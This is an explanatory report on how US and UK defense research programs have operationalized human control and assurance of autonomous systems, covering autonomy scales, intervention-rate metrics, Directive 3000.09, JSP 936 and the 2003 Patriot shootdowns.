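# How Defense Research Programs Have Defined and Measured Assurance and Human Control of Autonomous Systems

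## How a defense research program turns an aim into a measure

Defense research programs pay companies, universities and laboratories to develop technology that armed forces may later use. Some work on autonomous systems, meaning aircraft, vehicles, ships and software that pursue a goal with little or no supervision. The officials who fund this work want people to keep control of the machine, and they want good grounds for expecting it to behave safely. These aims are too general for a contractor to know what to build or a tester to know what to check. Before a program can spend money on "human control" or "trust", someone has to replace the phrase with something a tester can observe and score. Researchers call this operationalizing a notion. The funded teams will work toward the chosen score, so the choice matters a great deal.

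### Who does the research and who does the testing

Most of the programs described here belong to the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War. Congress gave the department $143.7 billion for research, development, testing and evaluation in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). About 13 percent of that, $18.9 billion, went to science and technology, the budget heading for basic research, applied research and early technology development.

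Nearly all of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's (DARPA) funding falls under that heading. The department founded the agency in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. DARPA puts its enacted budget for fiscal year 2026 at $4.3 billion. It runs no laboratories, so about 100 program managers hand the work to outside teams. In fiscal year 2020, companies did 62 percent of the work, universities 18 percent, and government bodies such as federal laboratories 11 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021).

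The Army, Navy and Air Force each run research organizations, such as the Air Force Research Laboratory, to meet their own needs. DARPA is separate from them by design, so that its managers can pursue ideas that no service has formally asked for.

The Pentagon's test offices get involved later, when a system is being prepared for delivery to the troops. Engineers first run developmental tests to check the system against its technical requirements, and military users then run operational tests under realistic conditions. The National Academies describe these as separate phases with a certification step between them. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the operational tests. Congress created that office in 1983 after a run of weapons failures, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the watchdog group POGO. The office's civilian posts fell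 from 89 in May 2025 to 45 in January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's audit agency, GAO.

A good score in a DARPA program is therefore a reason to keep funding an idea. It does not clear a system for use.

### How a DARPA program runs

Anyone who proposes a DARPA program must answer the eight questions in the *Heilmeier Catechism*, drawn up by George Heilmeier, the agency's director from 1975 to 1977. The first is what the proposer is trying to do, stated without jargon, and the last is what mid-term and final "exams" will check for success. A manager who wants a program on trust in machines must therefore explain how trust will be tested before the program begins.

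Program managers have unusual freedom but little time. They can select teams with or without peer review and, if their superiors agree, stop a project that misses milestones set before the program began. Most stay three to five years, and DARPA has told small businesses that a program typically ends when its manager leaves. Managers therefore need measures that can show results within a few years.

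The manager publishes a solicitation, usually called a "broad agency announcement", in which DARPA names a general area of interest and leaves bidders to propose their own methods. The winning teams, or "performers", work in phases. At the end of each phase, the agency judges their results against the program metrics, which are numbers set out in the solicitation.

Assured Autonomy, which DARPA (2017) announced in August of that year, is a typical case. It dealt with vehicles that contain learned components, meaning parts whose behavior comes from training on data and not from written rules. Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for prospective bidders, split the work into four areas:

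- tools for designing and verifying such vehicles
- run-time monitors, which watch a system in operation and warn or intervene when a stated condition fails
- methods for building safety arguments and updating them during operation
- test vehicles or simulators, along with the problems that the other teams would have to solve on them

A company that won work in the last area could not hold a contract in the other three, so no company would set the problems for its own tools. The schedule had one phase of 18 months and two of 15, and the targets tightened with each phase. Run-time monitors, for instance, could add up to 50 percent to the system's computing load in the first phase but only 10 percent in the last. Neema offered these figures as illustrations and asked bidders to propose metrics suited to their own approaches, which gave the teams some say in how DARPA would measure them.

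Many programs also have an independent evaluator, which tests the funded teams' work but did not build it. Under DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), teams spent the first 18 months on test problems of their own choosing and the next 30 on common problems from a government evaluator. For In the Moment, a program on delegating medical triage to algorithms, DARPA (2023) hired the company CACI International to design and run the evaluation. In DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), a solicitation on the ethics of autonomous weapons, government testers score the work at the end of each phase, and the scores help decide whether a team's funding continues.

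### Autonomy, human control and assurance

DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* program page defines autonomy as a system's ability to reach its goals alone, or with very little human oversight, in complex, hard-to-predict surroundings. This definition allows for degrees of autonomy. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what the remaining supervision consists of, which the definition doesn't specify.

Human control here means a person's ability to direct, supervise, correct or stop a system in time to change the outcome. DARPA's programs have differed in which of these four activities they concentrated on.

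In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program, the pilot directs the software and may choose the strategy and targets while the software flies the maneuvers. Supervising means watching a system's output for trouble, as in the XAI solicitation's example of an intelligence analyst who must weed out an algorithm's false alarms and notice when its behavior drifts. The same solicitation put correcting at the top of its scale of difficulty. A user who understood a system well enough could find and fix its mistakes, but DARPA warned that this was beyond most machine learning of the time. The ASIMOV solicitation includes stopping among its examples of reliable behavior, describing a system designed so that it can "disengage or deactivate" when it does something unintended.

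A person can have one of these powers without the others. For example, a train passenger with an emergency brake can stop the train but cannot steer it, and would struggle to tell whether the driver had missed a signal.

In some programs, nobody reviews individual decisions. DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022) is about "human-off-the-loop" decisions, which a system makes without a human "in the loop" to take part in each one. Human control then consists mainly of the earlier choice to delegate.

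Assurance is justified confidence, backed by stated evidence, that a system will behave safely and correctly under stated conditions. This definition is stricter and more useful than the one in Neema's briefing, "a positive declaration intended to give confidence", because a declaration can give unjustified confidence. Engineers set out the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the test results, proofs and assumptions it depends on.

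Human control and assurance depend on each other. DARPA observed on its Assured Autonomy page that existing safety standards were developed mainly for systems that have a human in the loop and stop learning once deployed. A safety argument that relies on an alert operator is weaker when the operator is absent or has twenty other machines to watch.

### The test specification

A claim about control or assurance becomes testable once someone has defined five things: the property claimed, what testers observe, the pass mark, the test conditions and who judges the result. These make up the test specification, and changing any of them can change the verdict on the same system.

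Suppose a program manager wants a patrol drone that flies its route by itself, and writes in the solicitation that "the operator stays in control of the drone." The route passes near a hospital that the drone must not fly over. Here are two fair ways to test whether the drone meets the requirement, with invented numbers.

| Part of the specification | Stop test | Watch test |
|---|---|---|
| Property claimed | The operator can halt the drone | The operator notices a wrong turn toward the hospital and halts the drone in time |
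| What testers observe | Seconds from a spoken signal until the drone hovers in place | Whether the drone halts before the hospital boundary |
| Pass mark | 2 seconds or less in 95 of 100 trials | A halt in time after 90 of 100 wrong turns |
| Test conditions | One drone, a clear radio link, an operator waiting for the signal | Four drones, a long shift, wrong turns without warning, 10 seconds from each turn to the boundary |
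| Judge | Staff of a government test range | Staff of a government test range |

In the stop test, the operator hears the signal and presses the button within half a second. The radio link and the braking take another second. The drone nearly always hovers within 1.5 seconds, comfortably inside the pass mark.

In the watch test, the same operator watches four screens. The operator usually takes nine seconds to notice the wrong turn and another three to decide that it is an error. The link and the braking add one second, so the drone stops 13 seconds after the turn and three seconds after crossing the boundary. It fails the test even though the software and the stop button are the same.

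The difference comes down to a sum. A person has control in the sense that matters only if

*time to notice + time to decide + time to act ≤ time available*

and the stop test has reduced the first two terms almost to nothing by telling the operator when to press. Notice, too, that the contractor could pass the watch test without touching the drone, by giving each operator one drone in place of four, or by adding an alarm that sounds at a wrong turn. Control in this sense belongs to the person, the machine and the workload together. A contractor who sells only the machine cannot promise it.

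### Proxy measures and construct validity

Stopping time is a proxy measure, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Research programs in this field have to use proxies because they cannot measure control directly and would never start if they waited for a perfect measure.

A good proxy has high construct validity, a term from psychological testing for how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. Stopping time has high construct validity as a measure of whether the operator can halt the drone, but low validity as a measure of whether the operator stays in control, because it leaves out the noticing and deciding that determined the outcome.

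A weak proxy can also lead a program to work on the wrong problem. If the contractor spent a year improving the radio and the brakes and cut their share of the stopping time from 1 second to 0.2, the stop-test result would fall from 1.5 seconds to 0.7. That would look like excellent progress in a review, but in the watch test the drone would still halt too late, after 12.2 seconds.

The watch test is better, but it also has gaps. An operator who halted every drone every few seconds would catch all 100 wrong turns but get no patrolling done, so testers would also have to count needless halts. Operators who know that testers have planted errors probably watch more closely than they would after weeks of quiet nights on a deployment. With only 100 wrong turns in the test, even a perfect record of timely halts is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true failure rate of about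 3 percent, which may be far too high for a hospital.

DARPA has sometimes said that it was using a proxy. In the ITM solicitation, it defined trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. It proposed a score for how closely the algorithm's way of deciding matches that person's, and called the score "a proxy for the perceived risk" of delegating. Experiments still need to test whether a closer match makes people more willing to delegate, since someone might see that an algorithm decides exactly as they do and still refuse to delegate to it.

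### The programs in order

Some of the ideas are older than these programs or come from outside DARPA. Engineers have drawn up scales of autonomy since the 1970s. Pentagon policy has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012, and since 2014 Air Force F-16s have flown with a system that takes over from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. The DARPA programs begin with XAI and include a later assurance effort, which DARPA opened to bidders with *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022).

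| Opened | Program | What it tried to measure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Explainable AI (XAI) | Whether explanations help a user understand and manage a learned system |
| August 2017 | Assured Autonomy | How far evidence of safety can extend to vehicles with learned components |
| 2019 | Air Combat Evolution (ACE) | Whether a pilot's trust matches what the autonomy can do in a dogfight |
| March 2022 | In the Moment (ITM) | Whether people delegate more readily to an algorithm that decides as they would |
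| June 2022 | ANSR | Assurance for systems that join neural networks to symbolic reasoning |
| January 2024 | ASIMOV | How ethically difficult a military scenario is, and how ready an autonomous weapon is for it |

Programs can change their terms. The 2022 solicitation for In the Moment used the term "algorithmic decision-makers". DARPA now describes the same program as a study of whether aligning "super intelligence" with individual people affects their willingness to delegate. Results about algorithmic decision-makers do not necessarily apply to super intelligence.

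### Why the record is mostly American

DARPA chooses its teams by open competition, so it has to publish what it wants and, often, how it will measure results. Congress also publishes its own audits and research reports. Defense ministries in other countries fund work on autonomy too, but they seldom publish the scores a project must reach in each phase, so a history of how programs measured control has to rely heavily on American sources.

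The public record is incomplete even for American programs. Some were designed to be open. DARPA required unclassified test platforms for Assured Autonomy and planned In the Moment as basic research that would need no restricted information. ASIMOV is less open. DARPA expected unclassified proposals, but the program has a guide to "controlled unclassified information", which the government restricts without classifying. For SABER, a 2025 program on the security of battlefield AI, DARPA set a deadline for bidders to give notice of any classified proposal they were preparing. The budget account that pays for DARPA also contains classified funding.

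The public record is therefore weighted toward early research, much of it done in simulators or on stand-in vehicles, and toward what programs intended to achieve. Anyone can read the pass marks in a solicitation, but the scores may stay with the agency and its contractors unless the teams publish them. In XAI, for example, DARPA asked teams to post their evaluation results on a website for the program's performers.

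## Levels of autonomy and rates of human intervention

The oldest way to measure human control is to measure how much of the work a machine does without a person. Engineers either assign the machine a level on a numbered scale, usually based on its design, or put it to work and count how often someone has to step in. Both methods are easy to use, but they provide little information about what the person is doing.

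### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale of autonomy came out of research on undersea work in the 1970s. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and the main alternative was teleoperators, remotely controlled vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms. Murky water and signal delays made them hard to steer by hand, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs alone. Thomas Sheridan's group at MIT worked on a compromise called supervisory control, in which a computer handles short stretches of the work while a person monitors it and steps in when necessary. The Office of Naval Research funded the work, according to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, which was building its own undersea mechanical arm.

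*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. Later researchers mostly use a slightly reworded version, which is roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
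| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The biggest step is from level 5 to level 6. Up to level 5, the machine acts only if the operator does something. From level 6 on, it goes ahead even if the operator does nothing, so a level 6 machine would keep running if its operator fell asleep, while a level 5 machine would stop.

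Real machines are often hard to assign to a level. In the late 1970s a student in Sheridan's laboratory was developing a system to take a nut off a bolt. The operator placed the mechanical arm on the nut and pressed a button. The computer then gave the nut half a turn, pulled, measured the resistance, and repeated this until the nut came free, after which it returned control to the operator. The operator could take over at any time by pulling on a control stick or pressing a stop button. The computer unscrewed the nut at about level 7, but the operator still chose which nut to remove, which is level 1.

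Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, scored four functions separately: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. A surveillance system that films a road and picks out suspicious vehicles, but lets its operator make every decision, would score high on the first two functions and low on the others.

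They also argued that automation changes a person's work instead of just removing some of it, and can add new coordination duties. Designers should therefore choose levels of automation mainly by their effect on how well people perform. This standard is demanding because designers cannot meet it by inspecting the machine alone.

Some projects defined a separate set of autonomy levels for each task. The drone-control project *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* did this for allocating work, planning routes, analyzing imagery and controlling weapons. A control station designed this way can plan routes automatically while the operator keeps control of the weapons.

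### Scales for what the machine can do

In 2000 the Pentagon wanted a measure of autonomy for its fixed-wing drones, which led to a scale of ten "autonomous control levels". A team at the Air Force Research Laboratory explained in 2002 that it had borrowed measures from people who study pilots because its software was replacing a pilot's decisions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question*, the team settled on the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a standard Air Force account of decisions in combat.

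An aircraft at level 1 flies by remote guidance. At level 2 it can diagnose its own faults, at level 3 it adapts to failures and flight conditions, and at level 4 it can replan its route on board. Higher levels concern groups of aircraft, ending with fully autonomous swarms at level 10. Because the scale rates skill and teamwork, a swarm could reach level 10 even if a commander could recall it at any moment.

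Pentagon planners soon used the levels to set goals. They plotted aircraft on a chart of autonomy level by year, extending to 2025, with drones of the time, such as the Predator, near the bottom. The Pentagon's *UAS Roadmap 2005* said that progress in delivering weapons from drones depended on "increasing levels of autonomy", because such missions require many decisions in a short time.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, sponsored a broader scheme called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). People from more than 20 government organizations, military and civilian, came to the first workshop in 2003. After 17 workshops, NIST published a framework with three axes:

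- human independence, or how little the system relies on people
- mission complexity, which covers such things as the number of subtasks, the teamwork required and the amount of replanning
- environmental complexity, or how hard the surroundings make the job

The group argued for three axes because a system may need little human help only because its task and environment are simple. A washing machine, for example, needs nobody during a wash, yet few people would call it highly autonomous.

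Each axis has its own metrics. One measure of human independence is the time people spend intervening divided by the length of the mission. For environmental complexity the group proposed

*environmental complexity = possible choices ÷ choices that achieve the goal*

A robot in an open field can go in any direction, so its score is 1. If only one of 20 paths leads through a pile of rubble, the score is 20, and if none do, the score is infinite. The group saw that the score leaves out how wide a path is. A robot with only one path across a bridge may score 1 whether the bridge is wide or barely wider than its wheels.

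Combining the metrics was harder. In one of NIST's worked examples, a subtask scores 6 on a metric with a weight of 1 and 8 on a metric with a weight of 1.2, for a combined score of (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give 7.1. The group had not settled whether the weights should add up to a fixed number.

It also expressed doubt that one overall number would mean much. A system that scores 5 on all three axes has a total of 15, the same as one that scores 2 for mission, 5 for environment and 8 for independence, although the second system does a much simpler job with much less help.

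### One drone on four scales

The patrol drone from the earlier example shows how much the scales can differ. Suppose staff draw its route before takeoff. The drone follows the route by itself and can handle wind or a weak motor, but it cannot plan a new route. One operator watches four of these drones and spends three minutes per hour sending commands to each one. The scores below are a reasonable reading of each scale, though another tester might score the drone differently.

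| Scale | The drone's score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 7 out of 10 | It turns without asking, and the operator sees the turn on a screen |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | High for gathering information and for flying, low for analysis and for choosing the route | People interpret the video and draw the route |
| Air Force control levels | 3 out of 10 | It adapts to failures and weather but cannot replan its route |
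| ALFUS, human independence only | Anywhere from about 1 to nearly 10 | The answer depends on what counts as human involvement |

The last row uses NIST's reference table, which links levels of independence to the share of time that people spend interacting with the system. A share of 6 to 35 percent corresponds to a level of about 7, and 66 to 95 percent to a level of about 1. Three minutes an hour is 5 percent, which would put the drone above level 7. If watching also counts, each drone takes up 25 percent of the operator's time, and the level is about 7. But the table also describes a level 1 system as one for which a human supplies the waypoints, as the staff do here.

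A system can score differently on these scales because they measure different things. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* separates three meanings of autonomy: the command relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision it makes. Sheridan and Verplank's scale mostly measures the command relationship, while the Air Force's mostly measures complexity, so a drone can score 7 on one and 3 on the other.

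All of them have a serious weakness as measures of human control, because they can miss a change in how many drones an operator has to watch. Giving the operator one drone to watch instead of four might keep it away from the hospital, but the drone would stay at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and at level 3 on the Air Force's. ALFUS would register the change only if testers counted watching as interaction or scored the operator's workload, for which the group had no agreed scale.

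### The argument over dropping levels

In July 2012 the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended abandoning levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many of the Pentagon-funded studies of levels and thought they gave designers little help. Sheridan's levels were meant to describe how a person and a machine were working together at a given moment, but planners had misread them as a series of stages for developers to work through.

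The Board objected mainly that a vehicle performs many functions at once. A drone might navigate by itself while its crew aims the camera and decides whether to fire, and they might divide the work differently at landing. A contractor who has to deliver a "level 6 aircraft" cannot tell which function the number refers to.

The Board also thought that levels focused attention on the machine rather than the people using it. Developers added functions to reach the next level and neglected the displays that operators needed to check what the machine was doing. The resulting designs coped badly with surprises, and the services had to supply extra staff to compensate. The Board added that levels fed fears of uncontrolled machines, when there are no fully autonomous systems, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers".

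The Board proposed that designers consider three things about each system instead of levels: which people in the chain of command it supports, how the division of work changes during a mission, and what the design gives up for its benefits. For example, software that finds the best plan for expected conditions may cope badly when conditions change. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a Pentagon briefing at an industry conference, cited this framework as part of its starting point.

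The Board's diagnosis is persuasive, but its proposed replacement is hard to turn into a test, because a program manager can ask a contractor to examine a trade-off but cannot easily set a standard for passing that examination. The Board recognized part of this problem and called for research on metrics for how a system interacts with its supervisor and how much users trust it.

Levels of autonomy have survived partly because someone must be held responsible for accidents. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* points out that different rules may apply to systems at different levels. According to RoboticLab's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy*, the levels for cars have become shorthand for what people can expect and the subject of legal battles. On the car industry's scale, the driver must supervise constantly at level 2 but can stop supervising at level 3 until the car issues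 a request to take over. A court can use that distinction, but eVTOL News draws a sharper one, in which a task is either autonomous or supervised and people who hand it over without supervision accept liability for it.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued four months after the Board's report, sorts weapons by the operator's role in selecting targets. Ten years later, the Mitchell Institute's *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022) recommended that the Air Force develop a new framework with autonomy levels, partly because NIST's framework did not specifically address aircraft.

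The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Board objected to giving a whole vehicle one level for a whole mission. Assigning responsibility only requires giving a level to one task at one time, which avoids most of the Board's criticism. But the level then shows only who is supposed to act, and that person may be unable to. For example, the operator of the four drones was responsible for stopping them but had 10 seconds to do a job that took 13.

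### Counting interventions

The other approach is to count how often a person has to intervene while the machine is operating. This count measures performance in the field, and developers of ground robots often report it as interventions per kilometer.

To pass DARPA's Grand Challenge races across the Mojave Desert, a vehicle had to finish the course with no human driving, even by remote control. In 2004 the best vehicle covered about 12 kilometers of a 229-kilometer course. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 212-kilometer course, and the winner averaged about 31 kilometers per hour.

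RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), which DARPA began in 2021, had the harder aim of developing software that could drive any suitably equipped vehicle off-road at useful speeds without GPS or a premade map. In the first experiment, in 2022, the teams made more than 40 autonomous runs of about three kilometers each and reached speeds just under 32 kilometers per hour. In late 2023, vehicles with nobody aboard covered more than 240 kilometers at up to 48 kilometers per hour.

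DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) reports that vehicles crossed complex terrain "without human intervention" in the program's last tests, in autumn 2025. Army engineers used one to carry a mine-clearing charge, and soldiers in a large exercise sent others on long-range reconnaissance. The program manager said robots could now take over missions that send human scouts 12 or 15 kilometers into enemy territory.

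These results are impressive, and soldiers with a real use for the vehicles took part. But neither the announcement nor the trade-press account, Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*, gives an intervention rate, so "without human intervention" could describe one good run or every run. Its meaning also depends on whether a remote stop, a new waypoint or a tow out of a ditch counts as an intervention.

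As in the watch test, a perfect record only puts an upper limit on the true rate. If interventions occur independently and at a constant rate, a team would need about 300 kilometers without one to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below one per 100 kilometers. Fifteen kilometers without an intervention would show only that the rate is below one per 5 kilometers.

Speed also complicates the comparison. At one intervention every 10 kilometers, a robot moving at 5 kilometers per hour needs help every two hours, while one moving at 50 kilometers per hour needs it every 12 minutes. The faster robot needs a much more attentive supervisor, even though both have the same rate of intervention per kilometer.

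The number of interventions also does not show how much help a robot needed. One robot might get stuck once in a ten-hour mission and take a person 30 minutes to free, while another might need 30 corrections of ten seconds each in the same time. The first would look 30 times better by the number of interventions, but it would take up six times as much of its supervisor's time.

The most serious problem is that the rate depends on the supervisor as well as the robot:

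*interventions per km = errors per km × share of errors the supervisor catches + needless interventions per km*

Here are three invented trials of 1,000 kilometers each.

| Trial | Errors needing correction | Errors caught | Needless interventions | Total interventions | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable robot, attentive supervisor | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Poor robot, inattentive supervisor | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
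| Poor robot, attentive supervisor | 100 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 5 |

The first two trials have the same rate, one intervention per 100 kilometers, but the supervisor missed one error in the first and 90 in the second. An attentive supervisor makes the poorly performing robot much safer but its intervention rate ten times higher. A contractor paid for a low rate would therefore have a reason to prefer the inattentive supervisor.

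Supervisors may also see an error and choose not to intervene. eVTOL News notes that supervision requires the willingness to intervene as well as the ability. Someone who has watched a robot recover from 50 awkward moments may wait too long at the next one. Safety pilots who can disengage the AI in aircraft tests may do the same.

Testers can measure the robot's skill separately from the supervisor's attention by planting errors. If the supervisor in the second trial catches only 10 of 100 planted errors, or about a tenth, then ten genuine interventions suggest about 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 real errors, which is the correct figure. The method works only if the planted errors are about as hard to notice as the real ones, since a supervisor who catches every sudden swerve may still miss a vehicle that drifts slowly off its route.

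## Appropriate human judgment over the use of force

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, calls for designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when and how a weapon uses force. This standard concerns what a person must be able to do, whereas levels of autonomy and intervention rates describe how a person and a machine divide the work. DARPA's ASIMOV solicitation cites the directive, and a Senate bill would write the phrase into law, but the directive gives no way to measure these levels of judgment.

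### What the directive requires

The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile fired at a particular formation of tanks qualifies even though it steers itself. "Any tank of this model" is too broad to count as a specific group.
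- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

The directive sets requirements for how autonomous weapons are designed, tested and approved. It does not ban them or require a person to approve each shot. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request more input. Operators need displays they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries and look for unexpected behavior. If the weapon contains AI, they must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly.

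Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify that the weapon's design and the crew's training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment.

This senior review is not required for semi-autonomous weapons, or for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive it in cases of urgent military need.

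### Why the phrase has no measure

The directive supplies three of the five parts of a test specification: the property to test (appropriate human judgment), the test conditions (realistic ones) and the judges (the senior officials). It does not specify what testers should observe or what would count as a pass. Its glossary defines "operator" and "failure" but not "appropriate" or "human judgment".

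The omission was deliberate. American diplomats argued at United Nations talks in 2018 that no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation, and the directive covers everything from guided missiles to armed drones. An officer planning a strike in a city may have hours to study the target, while the crew of a missile battery may have seconds. Even John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory and a critic of careless automation, accepts this point in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He argues that operators who try to control each engagement too closely could be overwhelmed when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. A rule requiring human approval for every shot could then lead to the deaths of the people the battery is defending.

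Critics reply that a word as flexible as "appropriate" lets the Pentagon decide whether its own weapons comply. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an "inadequate response" to the risks. It also noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was publicly known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons.

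This secrecy matters because vague standards can work well when people can see how judges apply them. Courts, for example, have clarified what "reasonable care" means through published rulings, but nobody outside the Pentagon can learn from past reviews what "appropriate" means. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group, which made the review easier to follow, but it imposed no major new limits, according to experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023).

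The case for flexibility is a good argument against a single pass mark for all weapons, but not against making each weapon's developers state their own, which could be stricter for a patrol drone than for a missile battery. The directive goes part of the way toward this by telling the Pentagon's research chief to oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI, and to set research priorities that include minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. But those thresholds apply to the machine's performance, not to the operator's judgment.

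### Meaningful human control and the British rules

Many campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". The two phrases overlap in meaning, but a person can exercise judgment and then lose control. Suppose a commander studies a stretch of sea, finds only enemy warships there, and launches a weapon that will search the area for an hour. That decision may show excellent judgment, but if a hospital ship sails in after 40 minutes and nobody can recall the weapon, the commander no longer has control.

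"Meaningful" is as hard to measure as "appropriate". The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) bases its approach on meaningful human control "exercised through context-appropriate human involvement", which again raises the question of who decides what is appropriate.

JSP 936 covers far more than weapons, including software for personnel departments. It separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do, which makes it easier to audit than a general statement of principle. But the ministry chose not to provide a scale of dependability. Confidence in a system must be proportionate to how much people rely on it, and the officials who own the risk judge whether the evidence is good enough. The ministry also declined to list acceptable systems, on the grounds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it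 does.

The ministry calls the document an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of implementing it.

One of its recommendations is that when an AI system advises an operator, the project team should identify other sources of information and where they come from. An operator with nothing else to consult can only accept the system's advice or reject it blindly. American air-defense crews were close to that position in 2003.

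### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The two modes differ in the same way as levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight, so in principle they have a strong veto.

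According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but they used it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for a person to control each step. Anecdotal reports described close calls with friendly aircraft, but the Army came out of the war confident in the system. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the human side of automation, but it had little effect.

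During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In the first case, the system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the unit to fire in self-defense.

Commanders then had units keep the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to "ready". This safeguard was supposed to give people a second look at each target.

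The second shootdown happened with that safeguard in place. Radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order had the same effect as an order to fire. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found and shot down a US Navy F/A-18.

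Hawley counts the two shootdowns among 11 Patriot engagements, a rate of 18 percent. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile-defense performance a "substantial success". This is compatible with Hawley's figure because the Board's verdict concerns how well Patriot stopped enemy missiles, not whether it spared friendly aircraft.

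### What the crews could know and do

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air defense branch, asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate. Vane described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also worried about their "unwarranted trust in automation", according to the Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

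The crews had little to check the system against. The Army said in a briefing that electronic methods of identifying aircraft had shown "low reliability", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). In automatic mode, operators could do little to influence an engagement except stop it. The Army had trained crews largely through rote drills and taught them to trust the system without question. It had also reduced their training and experience after 1991. Hawley doubts that the crew that fired on the F/A-18 knew what it had hit.

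An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. The board established that the evidence existed, but human judgment also depends on whether someone with the director's training could have recognized its meaning in time. Hawley's view seems more convincing, since the director either did not know or did not remember that the order would launch an interceptor.

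The case also adds a condition to the earlier requirement that the operator be able to notice, decide and act within the time available. The operator needs information good enough to tell a correct engagement from a mistaken one. Without it, a crew able to press the stop button within a second might have no reason to press it.

A test of judgment would therefore have to include cases in which the machine is wrong. If a system in an exercise labels 200 tracks as enemy missiles, but only 190 are missiles and 10 are friendly aircraft, a crew that approves every engagement is right 95 percent of the time but shoots down all 10 aircraft. Testers would need separate scores for the share of friendly aircraft spared and the share of missiles engaged in time.

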